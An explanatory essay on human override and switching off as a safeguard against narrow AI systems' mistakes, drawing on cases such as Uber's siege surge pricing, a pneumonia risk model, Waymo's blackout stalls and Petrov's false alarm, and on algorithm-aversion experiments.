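# Human override and switching off as a safeguard against the mistakes of narrow AI systems

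## What does it mean to override or unplug an automated system?

Human override lets a person reject what an automated system produces, take over its task, or switch it off. Engineers have long built such controls into lifts, aircraft and factory machines, and lawmakers have begun to ask for them in AI, as the European Union does in Article 14 of its AI Act. A narrow AI system is built for one task and acts on a fixed set of inputs and a fixed measure of success. Override is appealing for such a system because a person nearby may be able to take account of something important that its inputs leave out.

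Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a typical narrow system, software that analyses CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A general-purpose system, such as a chatbot built on a large language model, takes on almost any task its user types in. A radiologist supervising the scan software knows beforehand that its errors will be missed bleeds or false alarms, but no one can list a chatbot's possible errors so briefly. Where several models or agents interact, Gaube and colleagues think real-time supervision may not be feasible at all.

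### Four things a firefighter can do to a lift

An ordinary lift controller is a simple narrow system, though few people would call it AI. Its main inputs are the call buttons, so in a fire somebody on the burning floor may press the button and bring a car full of passengers to the flames. American lifts therefore have a firefighters' mode. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, ASME (2007), specifies it in its safety code, and a model guideline for Massachusetts fire departments, *Firefighter's Elevator Key Switch* (2016), explains it to crews.

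The mode has two phases. In Phase I, a key switch in the lobby or a smoke detector recalls the cars to the main floor, or to another floor if the alarm comes from the main one, and the doors open. In Phase II, a firefighter turns a second key inside the car, and from then on the car obeys only the panel in front of that firefighter. The panel has separate controls for separate acts:

- The CALL CANCEL button wipes out all registered calls and halts a moving car at or before the next available landing. The firefighter has rejected a trip, and the lift stands ready for another.
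- A different floor button then gives the car a new destination, which corrects the trip.
- The key itself moves the job of deciding where the car goes from the controller to a person.
- The STOP switch cuts the power to the motor and the brake, and the car halts where it is. Turning the switch back to RUN does not send the car on its way: apart from levelling itself with the floor, it stays put until somebody enters a new call.

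The lift is an imperfect example because CALL CANCEL works only in Phase II, when trips are ordered by a firefighter rather than by the automatic system. The scan-reading software shows the same four acts more clearly. A radiologist can dismiss a flag, rewrite the finding in the report, or read the scan without the software, and the clinical lead can suspend the software for one kind of case.

A person overrides an automated system by rejecting, correcting or replacing its output or action while the system keeps running. In a takeover, control passes to a person, who then does the task. A stop, commonly called "unplugging" or "switching off", halts the system itself. A stop protects people only if it leaves the machine in a safe state, in which neither the halted system nor anything that depends on it does harm. For example, a lift can have a brake that clamps shut when the current fails.

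Lift engineers also had to decide who gets these powers. During a recall, the code disables the stop switches inside the car, presumably because a passenger who halted the car in a smoky shaft would defeat the recall. Under the Massachusetts guideline, only the incident commander may order the lifts back into automatic service. Neither the passenger nor the bystander is an overseer, the person assigned to watch a system and to override or stop it. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) also require an overseer to have systematic preparation, be in a position to monitor the system consciously, and be able to reduce its risks substantially by intervening, so having a button within reach is not enough.

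### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Writers on automation usually describe human involvement in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data and acts. A human in the loop takes part in each decision, while a human on the loop supervises and steps in when necessary. If nobody does either, the human is out of the loop. People use these phrases loosely. Baum and Laux note that "in the loop" has referred to both an annotator who labels training data and a manager who could, in theory, overrule a hiring recommendation.

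Their remedy is to ask what would happen if the person did nothing. If no decision could take effect, the person is in the loop, and they compare this role to a gate that every output has to pass through. If the decision would take effect anyway, but the person could have prevented or changed it, the person is on the loop, which they compare to a switch. Someone whose signature is required is therefore in the loop, even if they sign absent-mindedly. The requirement alone does not make them an overseer, because someone who approves everything reduces no risk.

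The same person can be in the loop for some of a system's decisions and on the loop for others. Baum and Laux imagine a car that changes lane only when the driver confirms, chooses its own route around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, but emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or object. A driver who can set the sensitivity of the brakes in advance still has some influence over the braking. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control, and they contrast it with synchronous control, in which a person can step in before a decision takes effect. Between the two they place asynchronous control, such as a weekly audit, which comes too late to change past decisions but may improve later ones.

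How much the person's answer can change is a separate matter. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, treat it with the tools of computability theory. The machine is a program that may put queries to a person at certain points, and the person is a function that supplies the answers. A query is "real" only if different answers open up different sets of possible outputs, and the power to halt the program does not count. This gives three arrangements:

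- With no real queries, the program's output depends on its input alone, and the person can only let it through or stop it. They call this trivial monitoring.
- With exactly one real query, whose answer becomes the output, the person has an endpoint action (in the language of the theory, a many-one reduction of the problem to the person).
- With more than one real query, and possibly no fixed limit on their number, there is involved interaction (a Turing reduction).

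A route planner can take any of these forms. It can offer the driver one route to accept or refuse, offer several to choose from, or plan the whole journey with the driver, starting with the choice of destination.

The two schemes classify the simplest planner differently. Chiodo and colleagues class trivial monitoring as a form of being on the loop. By Baum and Laux's test, a driver is in the loop if no route takes effect without the driver's consent. I don't think either scheme is mistaken, because they measure different things. Together they show that a person can be indispensable to a process and still have no way to improve its result, which the word "loop" obscures.

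### Levels of automation

An older way to describe the division of work is a scale with ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew it up in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, while studying remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Here are five of the levels, with everyday examples.

| Level | Who does what | Example |
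|---|---|---|
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few; the person chooses | A route planner offers three routes |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | A car changes lane once the driver confirms |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes within a set time | A laptop counts down to a restart that its user can cancel |
| 7 | The computer acts, then reports what it did | A navigation system switches route and announces the change |
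| 10 | The computer decides and acts without the person | An airbag inflates |

Baum and Laux point out that the step from level 5 to level 6 is unlike the others on the scale. A distracted person blocks the action at level 5 but lets it through at level 6. For a safeguard against mistakes, this is probably the most important difference between levels in the table.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects more broadly that a single scale implies more automation must mean less human control. His *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) replaces the scale with two axes, one for automation and one for human control. Lifts and cameras are highly automated, yet their users think of themselves as operating them. Airbags and anti-lock brakes combine high automation with low control because they leave no time for a person to intervene. Shneiderman also recalls that Sheridan was surprised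 at how seriously people had taken the levels. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors, accept that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The levels are still useful for labelling designs, but they are a poor guide to what operators will do.

That person's actions depend largely on situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is happening, comprehending what it means, and projecting what comes next. The procedure in the Massachusetts guideline uses all three. Before the crew leaves the lift, the operator presses the door button briefly and looks through the gap. Seeing smoke is perception, understanding that the floor is unsafe is comprehension, and foreseeing that the crew would walk out into the smoke is projection. If there is smoke, the operator takes the car down two floors and tries again.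 The doors help because they close by themselves if the operator releases the button before they are fully open.

### The argument for a final human control

The case for giving a person the last word rests on five premises, which people seldom spell out:

1. The machine will sometimes err.
2. A person can see the error.
3. The person can act in time.
4. The person's action is better than the machine's.
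5. People can do without the system, or at least without the output in question, once somebody has rejected it or switched it off.

If any one of the premises is false in a given case, the argument fails for that case. Because all of them must hold, their probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that the machine has erred and that each of the other four premises holds nine times in ten, given the ones before it. The safeguard then works in 0.9⁴ of cases, or about 66 per cent, and lets through about a third of the mistakes, although no single part of it looks weak.

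The best-known success satisfies all five. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, an officer in the Soviet air defence forces, received warnings of an American nuclear attack and judged them to be a malfunction. Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, who retell the episode in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), credit his understanding of the limits of machine analysis and note that he had 30 minutes to decide. They tell the story as a warning, because many present-day systems act in milliseconds, the people who supervise them grow bored, and the skill to question them fades as automation spreads. This is a strong objection to relying on override everywhere, but a weaker one for a slow system with a single task, such as the scan reader, whose users may have time to look again.

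Designers sometimes assume, without saying so, that a system cannot fail. According to Shneiderman, the designers of MCAS, an automatic flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, believed that it could not fail; the manual did not mention it, and pilots had no training in switching to manual control.

For the second premise to hold, the overseer needs a view of the case that does not come from the machine. Baum and Laux describe how a clinician who has worked for a long time with a warning system in intensive care may lose this independence and come to perceive danger much as the system does. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, is another threat. The job itself may not help either. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more posts with very high responsibility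 and very little to do.

The fourth premise is harder to meet when a person corrects an output than when they stop the machine. Correcting an output requires being able to do the task about as well as the machine, whereas, as Chiodo and colleagues note, recognising an error can be enough to stop it. But people make mistakes with the controls too. When a lift stalls, the Massachusetts guideline has the crew first check whether somebody pressed CALL CANCEL by accident. Some designs deliberately withhold a control for this reason. In Shneiderman's example, pilots can engage a jet engine's reverse thrust only when a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground.

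The fifth premise holds for firefighters because they can take the stairs. Under the guideline, if a lift behaves erratically, the crew leaves it at the next available landing, takes it out of service for the rest of the incident and walks. Losing the lift is tolerable because there is another way up, but it would be much less tolerable for a patient on the fortieth floor.

### What oversight is supposed to achieve

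Gaube and colleagues developed their framework out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They define human oversight as deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so having an overseer present is not enough.

Human oversight of an automated system can have three aims, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, and needs enough situation awareness to do so safely. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the machine together do better than either would alone.

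The lower end of the order is open to question, because handover may require somebody to perform the whole task at short notice, while an overseer who only has to spot an error and press a stop button needs less skill. Synergy plainly belongs at the top, because it requires the overseer to correct the machine's errors without overruling its correct outputs. An overseer who catches every mistake can still make the results worse by also overruling outputs that were right.

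## Why do narrow systems make mistakes that a person would see?

An override can correct only the mistakes that somebody recognises. Narrow systems make many such mistakes, often while working exactly as their designers intended. These mistakes have five common causes. The inputs may lack a decisive fact. The measure of success may be a poor stand-in for the goal. Each unit may handle its own case without considering the others. The world may have changed since the system was trained. The system may give no reliable sign that it cannot handle a case. A single failure often has more than one of these causes.

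### A decisive fact is missing

On 15 December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney, and police called on people to leave the area. Many of them opened the app of the ride company Uber. Its software raises fares when demand for rides exceeds the supply of cars, a practice known as surge pricing. The evacuation triggered surge pricing, according to SBS's *Uber says sorry over siege price hike*. While the gunman was still inside, CNN (2014) said fares had reportedly risen to four times their level before the siege.

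The software worked as designed. It used figures for the demand for rides and the supply of cars, and a siege can produce the same figures as the end of a rock concert. Anyone listening to the radio could tell the two apart. The psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example of a fact missing from the data is a broken leg, which invalidates an otherwise dependable forecast that a man will go to the cinema.

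Whether the higher price was a mistake is debatable. A spokesperson told CNN that surge pricing stayed on only to bring more drivers into the area, and more drivers could have taken more people out. But this works only if drivers are willing to head towards a siege, and until they arrive, the first cars go to whoever can pay a fourfold fare. Uber soon abandoned the defence. Writing for the company eight days later, Curran (2014), in *An Apology*, called the failure to stop surge pricing immediately "the wrong decision". By then, Uber had provided free rides out of the centre and refunded the higher fares.

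Human override should have been easy here, because staff could switch off the surge while the cars kept running, and the company could refund riders. Yet people at Uber left the surge on at first. The missing input explains why the fare rose but not why it stayed high, because the company plainly knew about the siege by the time its spokesperson defended the price.

Uber said it was working on a global policy for disasters, but designers can add inputs only for emergencies they have thought of. Sometimes the missing input is more ordinary, such as a second reading of the same quantity. The flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, relied on one sensor at a time.

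### The measure is a poor stand-in for the goal

In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The models predicted each patient's probability of death, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong.

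Neural networks made the best predictions. On one set of patients they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. The score is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The project also tried a method that produced rules people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

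The rule was true of the data because doctors usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home some of the patients who most needed to be admitted.

The measure of success was how well a model predicted deaths, while the hospital needed to know who would be safe at home. In symbols, the model estimated

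P(death | the patient's features),

under whatever care such patients had been getting, and the decision depended on

P(death | the patient's features, treatment at home).

The death rate a model predicts can be far below the rate patients would face without intensive care. Suppose, using invented numbers, that asthma patients have a 5 per cent chance of dying if treated in intensive care and a 25 per cent chance at home, and that doctors send 95 per cent of them to intensive care. The model then correctly predicts a death rate of 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 25, or 6 per cent. This is well below the death rate of about 11 per cent among all patients in the dataset that Caruana and colleagues later used. If the hospital acts on the prediction and sends asthma patients home, a quarter of them die.

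The usual test of a model would not have exposed the problem. Researchers set aside some patients during training and check the predictions on them afterwards, but those patients had received the same care as the rest. A model that had learned the asthma rule would score better on them than one that had not. Adding intensive care to the inputs would not easily fix the problem either, because the hospital needs the prediction before it decides on the care. There would presumably also be few asthma patients treated at home, so a model would have little data on the difference that intensive care makes.

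The same model can therefore be right for one purpose and dangerous for another. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) said a pneumonia model of this kind was good for health insurers but needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. Insurers want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, which is what the model estimates.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule too, and they knew ways to remove it. But they worried about similar rules that they could not see, such as one that rated pregnant women as low-risk because they too had received aggressive treatment. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct it by changing a single number. So the neural networks never decided anybody's care. People caught the mistake before it could do harm, by reading a model's rules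 rather than by spotting a strange score on a busy ward.

### Each unit handles its own case

Waymo runs driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and cross in turn. If a car's software is not certain enough that crossing is safe, the car sends a request to a remote agent and waits for confirmation.

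Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. it began to bring some of them back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume, and the agents fell behind. Some cars waited at dark junctions on streets that were already jammed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) described taxis that froze and caused traffic jams.

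For one car, waiting is a sensible precaution that delays other drivers by a minute or so. The delay grows when many cars wait at once, because each holds up traffic and lengthens the queue for a remote agent. No car could detect this from its view of one junction. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote agents treat each car as independent.

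Waymo's figures do not give the share of dark junctions at which a car got stuck, so it is hard to say how badly the cars did. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company later told the regulator that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, about two per car. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove off by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. But some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals, and Waymo says that it cannot always tell whether a car needed the help.

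They are also Waymo's own figures, and the company at first claimed that the number of stops was confidential. At a conference before the regulator on 9 January, its representative conceded that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). But according to the city, its emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one wait on hold lasted 53 minutes.

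Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, called this an "operational management failure" and told Fortune (2025) that it did not look like a software failure in the cars. Waymo's remedies fit that diagnosis, since they mostly concern the whole fleet. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and the company can mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars that have this information send fewer requests. A Waymo manager told city leaders that cars in such a region would not need to contact a remote agent about a dark signal, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

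Waymo responded to a failure of human confirmation by requiring less of it. This is reasonable if the flag is right, because the same fact applied at every junction and it is better to supply it once. But a wrong flag would mislead every car in the region at once.

### The world has moved away from the training data

Distribution shift means that the cases a system now handles differ from those it was trained on. The system can then make mistakes without anything in it breaking, because it keeps applying patterns that used to hold but don't in the new place or time.

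Medicine has many examples, and *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) describes several. Pneumonia detectors gave uneven results on X-rays from other hospital systems, and researchers found evidence that the software could learn the peculiarities of a hospital instead of the signs of disease. Some COVID-19 detectors relied on incidental features of the images and failed when moved to a new hospital. Toma and Yusupov argue against trying to automate all diagnosis, so they have a reason to collect failures. But they also cite a systematic review of radiology software tested at outside institutions, which found that most of the algorithms performed at least somewhat worse there.

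X-rays of children's wrists are a clear example. A growing bone has a layer of cartilage near its end, called a growth plate, which shows up on an X-ray as a dark line. Software trained on patients of mixed ages can fail completely on children because its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears, collapses. It reports fractures in uninjured wrists. A radiologist who knows that the patient is nine years old expects to see the line and doesn't mistake it for a fracture.

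A shift in the mix of patients can do harm even when each patient looks familiar. Toma and Yusupov imagine a pneumonia detector that catches 95 per cent of the people who have the disease and clears 90 per cent of those who do not. If a hospital uses it on 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have pneumonia, it flags 190 of those 200 along with 80 healthy people, so about 70 per cent of its alarms are right. If the hospital then uses it for routine screening, where only 20 in 1,000 have pneumonia, it flags 19 of those 20 along with 98 healthy people. Only 16 per cent of its alarms are then right, although the software and its error rates have not changed. A doctor who still trusts the alarms as much as before will be wrong about most of the patients it flags.

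### No reliable sign that a case is too hard

Many narrow systems attach a confidence score to their output, but a person who steps in only when the score is low may miss mistakes. The software calculates the score from the same inputs and learned patterns as the output, so the score may still be high when the decisive fact is not among the inputs. The Sydney software, for example, could have given complete confidence to its correct finding that demand exceeded supply.

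Toma and Yusupov suggest a second program that compares each patient with the training data and alerts the doctor when the patient is unusual. This could help with a child's wrist if the training set included few children. It would probably not help the pneumonia patient with asthma, because such patients were not unusual in the data. The model was wrong about what would happen if a hospital treated them differently.

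A system can also signal doubt too often. Waymo's cars asked for confirmation at a type of junction that they mostly crossed without trouble, and the company says it had set up these requests out of caution in its early days. Handing a case to a person because the system predicts it will do badly is called deferral. Lowering the level of doubt that triggers deferral lets fewer errors through but can overload the people who answer.

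A false alarm is worst when the system rates it as highly reliable. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile launch to Stanislav Petrov and rated the reliability of the alert as "highest".

### What Stanislav Petrov knew

The Soviet warning satellites watched the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the designers chose this view partly to avoid mistaking natural light for a launch. According to armscontrol.ru, the system still registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile launches that night, reporting five, one after another, as different clouds caught the light.

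Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* explains that Petrov doubted the alert mainly because the United States would have opened a nuclear war with a barrage. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, repeats what Petrov told the Washington Post years later, that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He also had doubts about the satellite system, and the radar operators had registered no missiles. In an interview for BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he said the strength of the alert had also made him suspicious, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks and he was not sure that this was possible in the circumstances.

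The computer also had the number five, but it checked only whether each flash looked like a missile. It had no information about how a war would begin, so it could not recognise that five missiles would be an odd way to start one. Petrov noticed this because he considered the flashes together. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a real attack had a 1 in 100 chance of starting with so few missiles, and that a false alarm would show a handful half the time. The number alone would then multiply the odds of a false alarm, relative to an attack, by fifty. Petrov is not known to have calculated anything.

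Petrov was less certain that the alarm was false than the legend suggests. Thirty years later he admitted that he had never been sure and put the odds at 50-50. Ground radar showed no missiles, but this was weak evidence at first because it cannot detect a missile that is still below the horizon. A real attack might also have begun with only five missiles, if it was a small strike intended to kill the Soviet leadership. He reported a malfunction to army headquarters and knew that he had been right only 23 minutes later, when nothing had happened.

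Petrov also broke the rules. The protocol required the duty officer to decide from the computer readouts, and the radar operators were only a support service. Petrov told the BBC that he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, and he believed that anyone else on that shift would have raised the alarm. If he was right, having a duty officer was a weak safeguard, and it worked that night only because he happened to be on duty.

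### Do people have the global view?

People often argue for human override on the grounds that a machine handles only one part of a situation while a person sees all of it. In each of these incidents somebody knew the decisive fact, but that person could not always act on it. The riders fleeing central Sydney could not lower the fare. The dispatchers in San Francisco knew that emergency crews needed a clear road, but they spent part of the evening on hold.

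A person overseeing a system through a screen may have less information than the system does. In their essay for the Carnegie Council, Leins and Kaspersen warn that remote overseers suffer from network delays and from "information poverty", because automated systems fail to capture some of what a person would need to know. They also argue that no one person can understand and oversee all the sensors, data and software of a complex system. This is a good argument against expecting one person to check everything, but an override could still be useful. Petrov didn't need access to the satellites' code to doubt that a war would start with five missiles.

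Some patterns are invisible to anyone who looks at one case at a time. When Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on 9,847 of the pneumonia patients, with 46 inputs for each, asthma again appeared to lower the risk. They could see this because the model adds up separate contributions from single inputs and from a few pairs, and a person can inspect each contribution as a graph. (It also predicted slightly better than logistic regression, with a score of 0.857 against 0.843, so in this case readability cost nothing in accuracy.)

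Besides the asthma rule, the graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate had a strange shape because 91 per cent of patients had a recorded rate of zero, which meant that nobody had measured the rate or that staff had assumed it was normal. A doctor at the bedside, who can feel a pulse, would have had no reason to suspect these problems in the data.

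Unfair errors can stay hidden in the same way. Toma and Yusupov cite studies in which chest X-ray software missed disease more often in underserved groups. A radiologist who finds one missed diagnosis cannot tell whether it belongs to such a pattern without comparing many cases across groups. Waymo's new alert also draws on many cases, since it reacts to a sudden increase in requests across the fleet.

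People therefore contribute two kinds of knowledge, and the same person seldom has both. Someone close to the case may know a fact that the inputs leave out, and can use it to override one output. An analyst with the records may find a fault that affects thousands of outputs, but usually too late to help the people already affected. The weekly audit that Baum and Laux class as asynchronous control uses the analyst's kind of knowledge. A hospital that relies only on doctors' overrides will probably miss the chest-pain pattern, but if it relies only on audits, it will wrongly send some patients home before anyone looks at the figures.

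### How much do general-purpose models help?

A general-purpose model takes in far more than counts of riders and cars. If a company gave one the morning's headlines along with the ride requests, it would very probably connect the rush to the siege. A model trained on medical textbooks might flag the asthma rule as suspicious. Because broad training covers more kinds of case, fewer are entirely unfamiliar, so these models should make fewer errors from missing facts and, to some extent, from distribution shift.

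More context helps only if it is correct and up to date. An American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) attributes the strike to the probable use of outdated data in Maven, a military command system made by Palantir, though the software's role is still disputed. Maven is not a chatbot, but it draws together far more information than a typical narrow system does, and that did not prevent the error. Palantir has since changed Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation.

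A general-purpose model probably gives no clearer sign of its own errors than a narrow one does. Toma and Yusupov describe a test by Hong and colleagues in which five leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, interpreted a CT scan of a head. One mistook a stroke caused by a blocked vessel for bleeding, which needs fundamentally different treatment, and placed it on the wrong side of the brain. The researchers then had each model grade all five answers. The models disagreed about what the scan showed; one read the damage as recent and another as old, so a second model would have been a poor check on the first. A single scan cannot establish an error rate, and developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones. Still, the result suggests that comparing models' answers with each other is no substitute for testing them against known diagnoses.

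Evidence on doctors who work with such models is mixed as well. Toma and Yusupov cite a randomised trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in the settings tested. In another evaluation, models were better at making some final diagnoses than at working through the possibilities when information was incomplete. This weakness is important here because incomplete information is what makes narrow systems fail.

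A fluent answer may also hide where its facts came from. Keating relays a news report that the American military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an analyst using AI had wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when somebody discovered the error. How the analyst used the AI is not public, so the mistake may have been mostly human. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts had always failed to question their data. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data comes from.

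Wider context does little to fix a badly chosen measure. A general-purpose model told to maximise ride revenue might correctly identify the siege and still raise the fare. Wider context also does not coordinate a fleet by itself, since a thousand copies of a model with that context can still block the same street if each plans only for its own passenger. Waymo could alert its cars to a blackout with a regional flag, without a general-purpose model.

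A chatbot is also harder to oversee than a system that reads scans, because it can go wrong in many more ways. A general-purpose model may make fewer of the mistakes that any bystander would notice, but the mistakes it does make may be harder for its overseer to anticipate.

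## What does a machine's error do to trust, and does the power to override restore it?

An overseer who catches a system's mistake must also decide how much to trust its next output. Overseers who trust the system too much let further mistakes through, and those who trust it too little reject good outputs along with bad ones. Having an override or off switch may affect this decision, because people seem more willing to tolerate an imperfect machine when they can correct it.

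### Too much trust and too little

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behavior. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but still work by hand because there is no time to engage it.

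Calibrated trust matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads people to rely on the system where it does not work. When a navigation system malfunctioned on the passenger ship Royal Majesty, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust falls short of the system's capabilities and leads people to reject useful help, as some paper mill operators did with automatic controllers. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) gives the example of drivers who keep control of a car although its automation could drive more safely and efficiently.

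Lee and See add that trust can be too coarse. Trust has low resolution if large differences in a system's capability only slightly change how much people trust it. Trust has high functional specificity if people trust or distrust particular functions of a system separately. A radiologist might trust fracture software on adults' wrists but distrust it on children's.

A wrong estimate of a system's accuracy does harm only when it changes what somebody does. Suppose a system is right in 80 per cent of cases, and its user would be right in 60 per cent without it. If a visible mistake lowers the user's estimate of the system's accuracy from 95 per cent to 70, the estimate goes from too high to too low, but the user should still keep using the system. If the estimate drops to 50 per cent, the user takes over, and the share of right answers falls from 80 per cent to 60. People therefore have to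 judge their own accuracy as well as the machine's, and they cannot learn how often they would err from seeing the machine make a mistake.

### What people chose after seeing a model err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied how people make this comparison. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than the alternative.

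In the first of their five experiments, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of a business school admissions officer. They read a few facts about real former students, such as their test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted each student's later success as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups of about 90. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a third made their own forecasts and also saw the model's, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The choice covered all ten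 students, so nobody who chose the model could overrule it for individual students.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, but seeing their own results did not similarly discourage people from using their own forecasts. The pattern also appeared when people ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers, and when they chose between the model and an earlier participant they had never met.

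Choosing the human forecaster cost participants money. The table gives each forecaster's average error in the paid forecasts, and the average bonus those forecasts would have earned, for the first experiment and the largest one, which had 1,036 participants.

| Task | Model's error | People's error | Bonus with the model | Bonus with own forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business-school students | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | $1.78 of $10 | $1.38 of $10 |
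| Airline passengers by state | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks | $0.49 of $1 | $0.30 of $1 |

Of the 741 participants in the five experiments who saw both sets of results, 610 (82 per cent) had seen the model do better in practice. In three of the four experiments with a comparison group, even those who had seen the model do better were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. In the fourth, the difference could have been due to chance. The effect was sometimes modest. In the largest experiment, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 63 per cent of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55 per cent of those who had.

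The business-school model was weak. If the students were spread evenly over the percentiles, someone who answered "50" every time would have been off by about 25 percentile points on average, only slightly worse than the model and better than the participants. The participants had good reason to be disappointed in the model, but not to think they could beat it. Rejecting the airline model is harder to defend, because it made about half as much error as they did.

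Seeing both sets of results made people's estimates of the model's performance more accurate on one measure and less accurate on another. In the largest experiment, the control group expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while people who had seen both sets of results expected about 16. The true figure was 6. But the control group put the model's average error at 5.1 ranks, and those who had seen both sets put it at 6.5, further from the true figure of about 4.3. This second group still expected the model to make more perfect predictions than they would themselves.

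Seeing the model's results lowered people's confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, but seeing the human forecaster's results significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one. Even people who were equally confident in both mostly chose the human, particularly after seeing the model's results. This suggests that most people will give up their own judgement for a model only if it seems clearly better.

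Participants credited the model with weighing information consistently, and people with learning from mistakes and improving with practice. In the business-school task, they also thought people were better at detecting exceptions. During the Sydney siege, a person could have detected an exception that Uber's software missed. But the participants had only the facts that the model had, so they had no way to learn of such an exception. They discarded a better tool when they had nothing to add to it. The experiments did not test how people would choose if they had information the tool lacked.

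### A small say in the forecast

The all-or-nothing choice may itself have put people off. In a second set of experiments, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants change the model's forecasts. One task was to predict how real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, given nine facts about each, and the other was the airline task again. The researchers told everyone the model's average error, which was 17.5 percentiles for the maths test.

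Participants again chose between the model and their own unaided forecasts. An earlier draft by Dietvorst and colleagues, which describes four experiments where the published paper has three, gives these shares:

| Task and participants | Permitted change to the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Maths test, in a laboratory | None | 32% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% |
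| | Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Airline passengers, online | None | 47% |
| | Up to 5 ranks on each | 75% |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 | 77% |
| Maths test, online | None | 47% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 71% |
| | Up to 5 percentiles on each | 71% |
| | Up to 2 percentiles on each | 68% |

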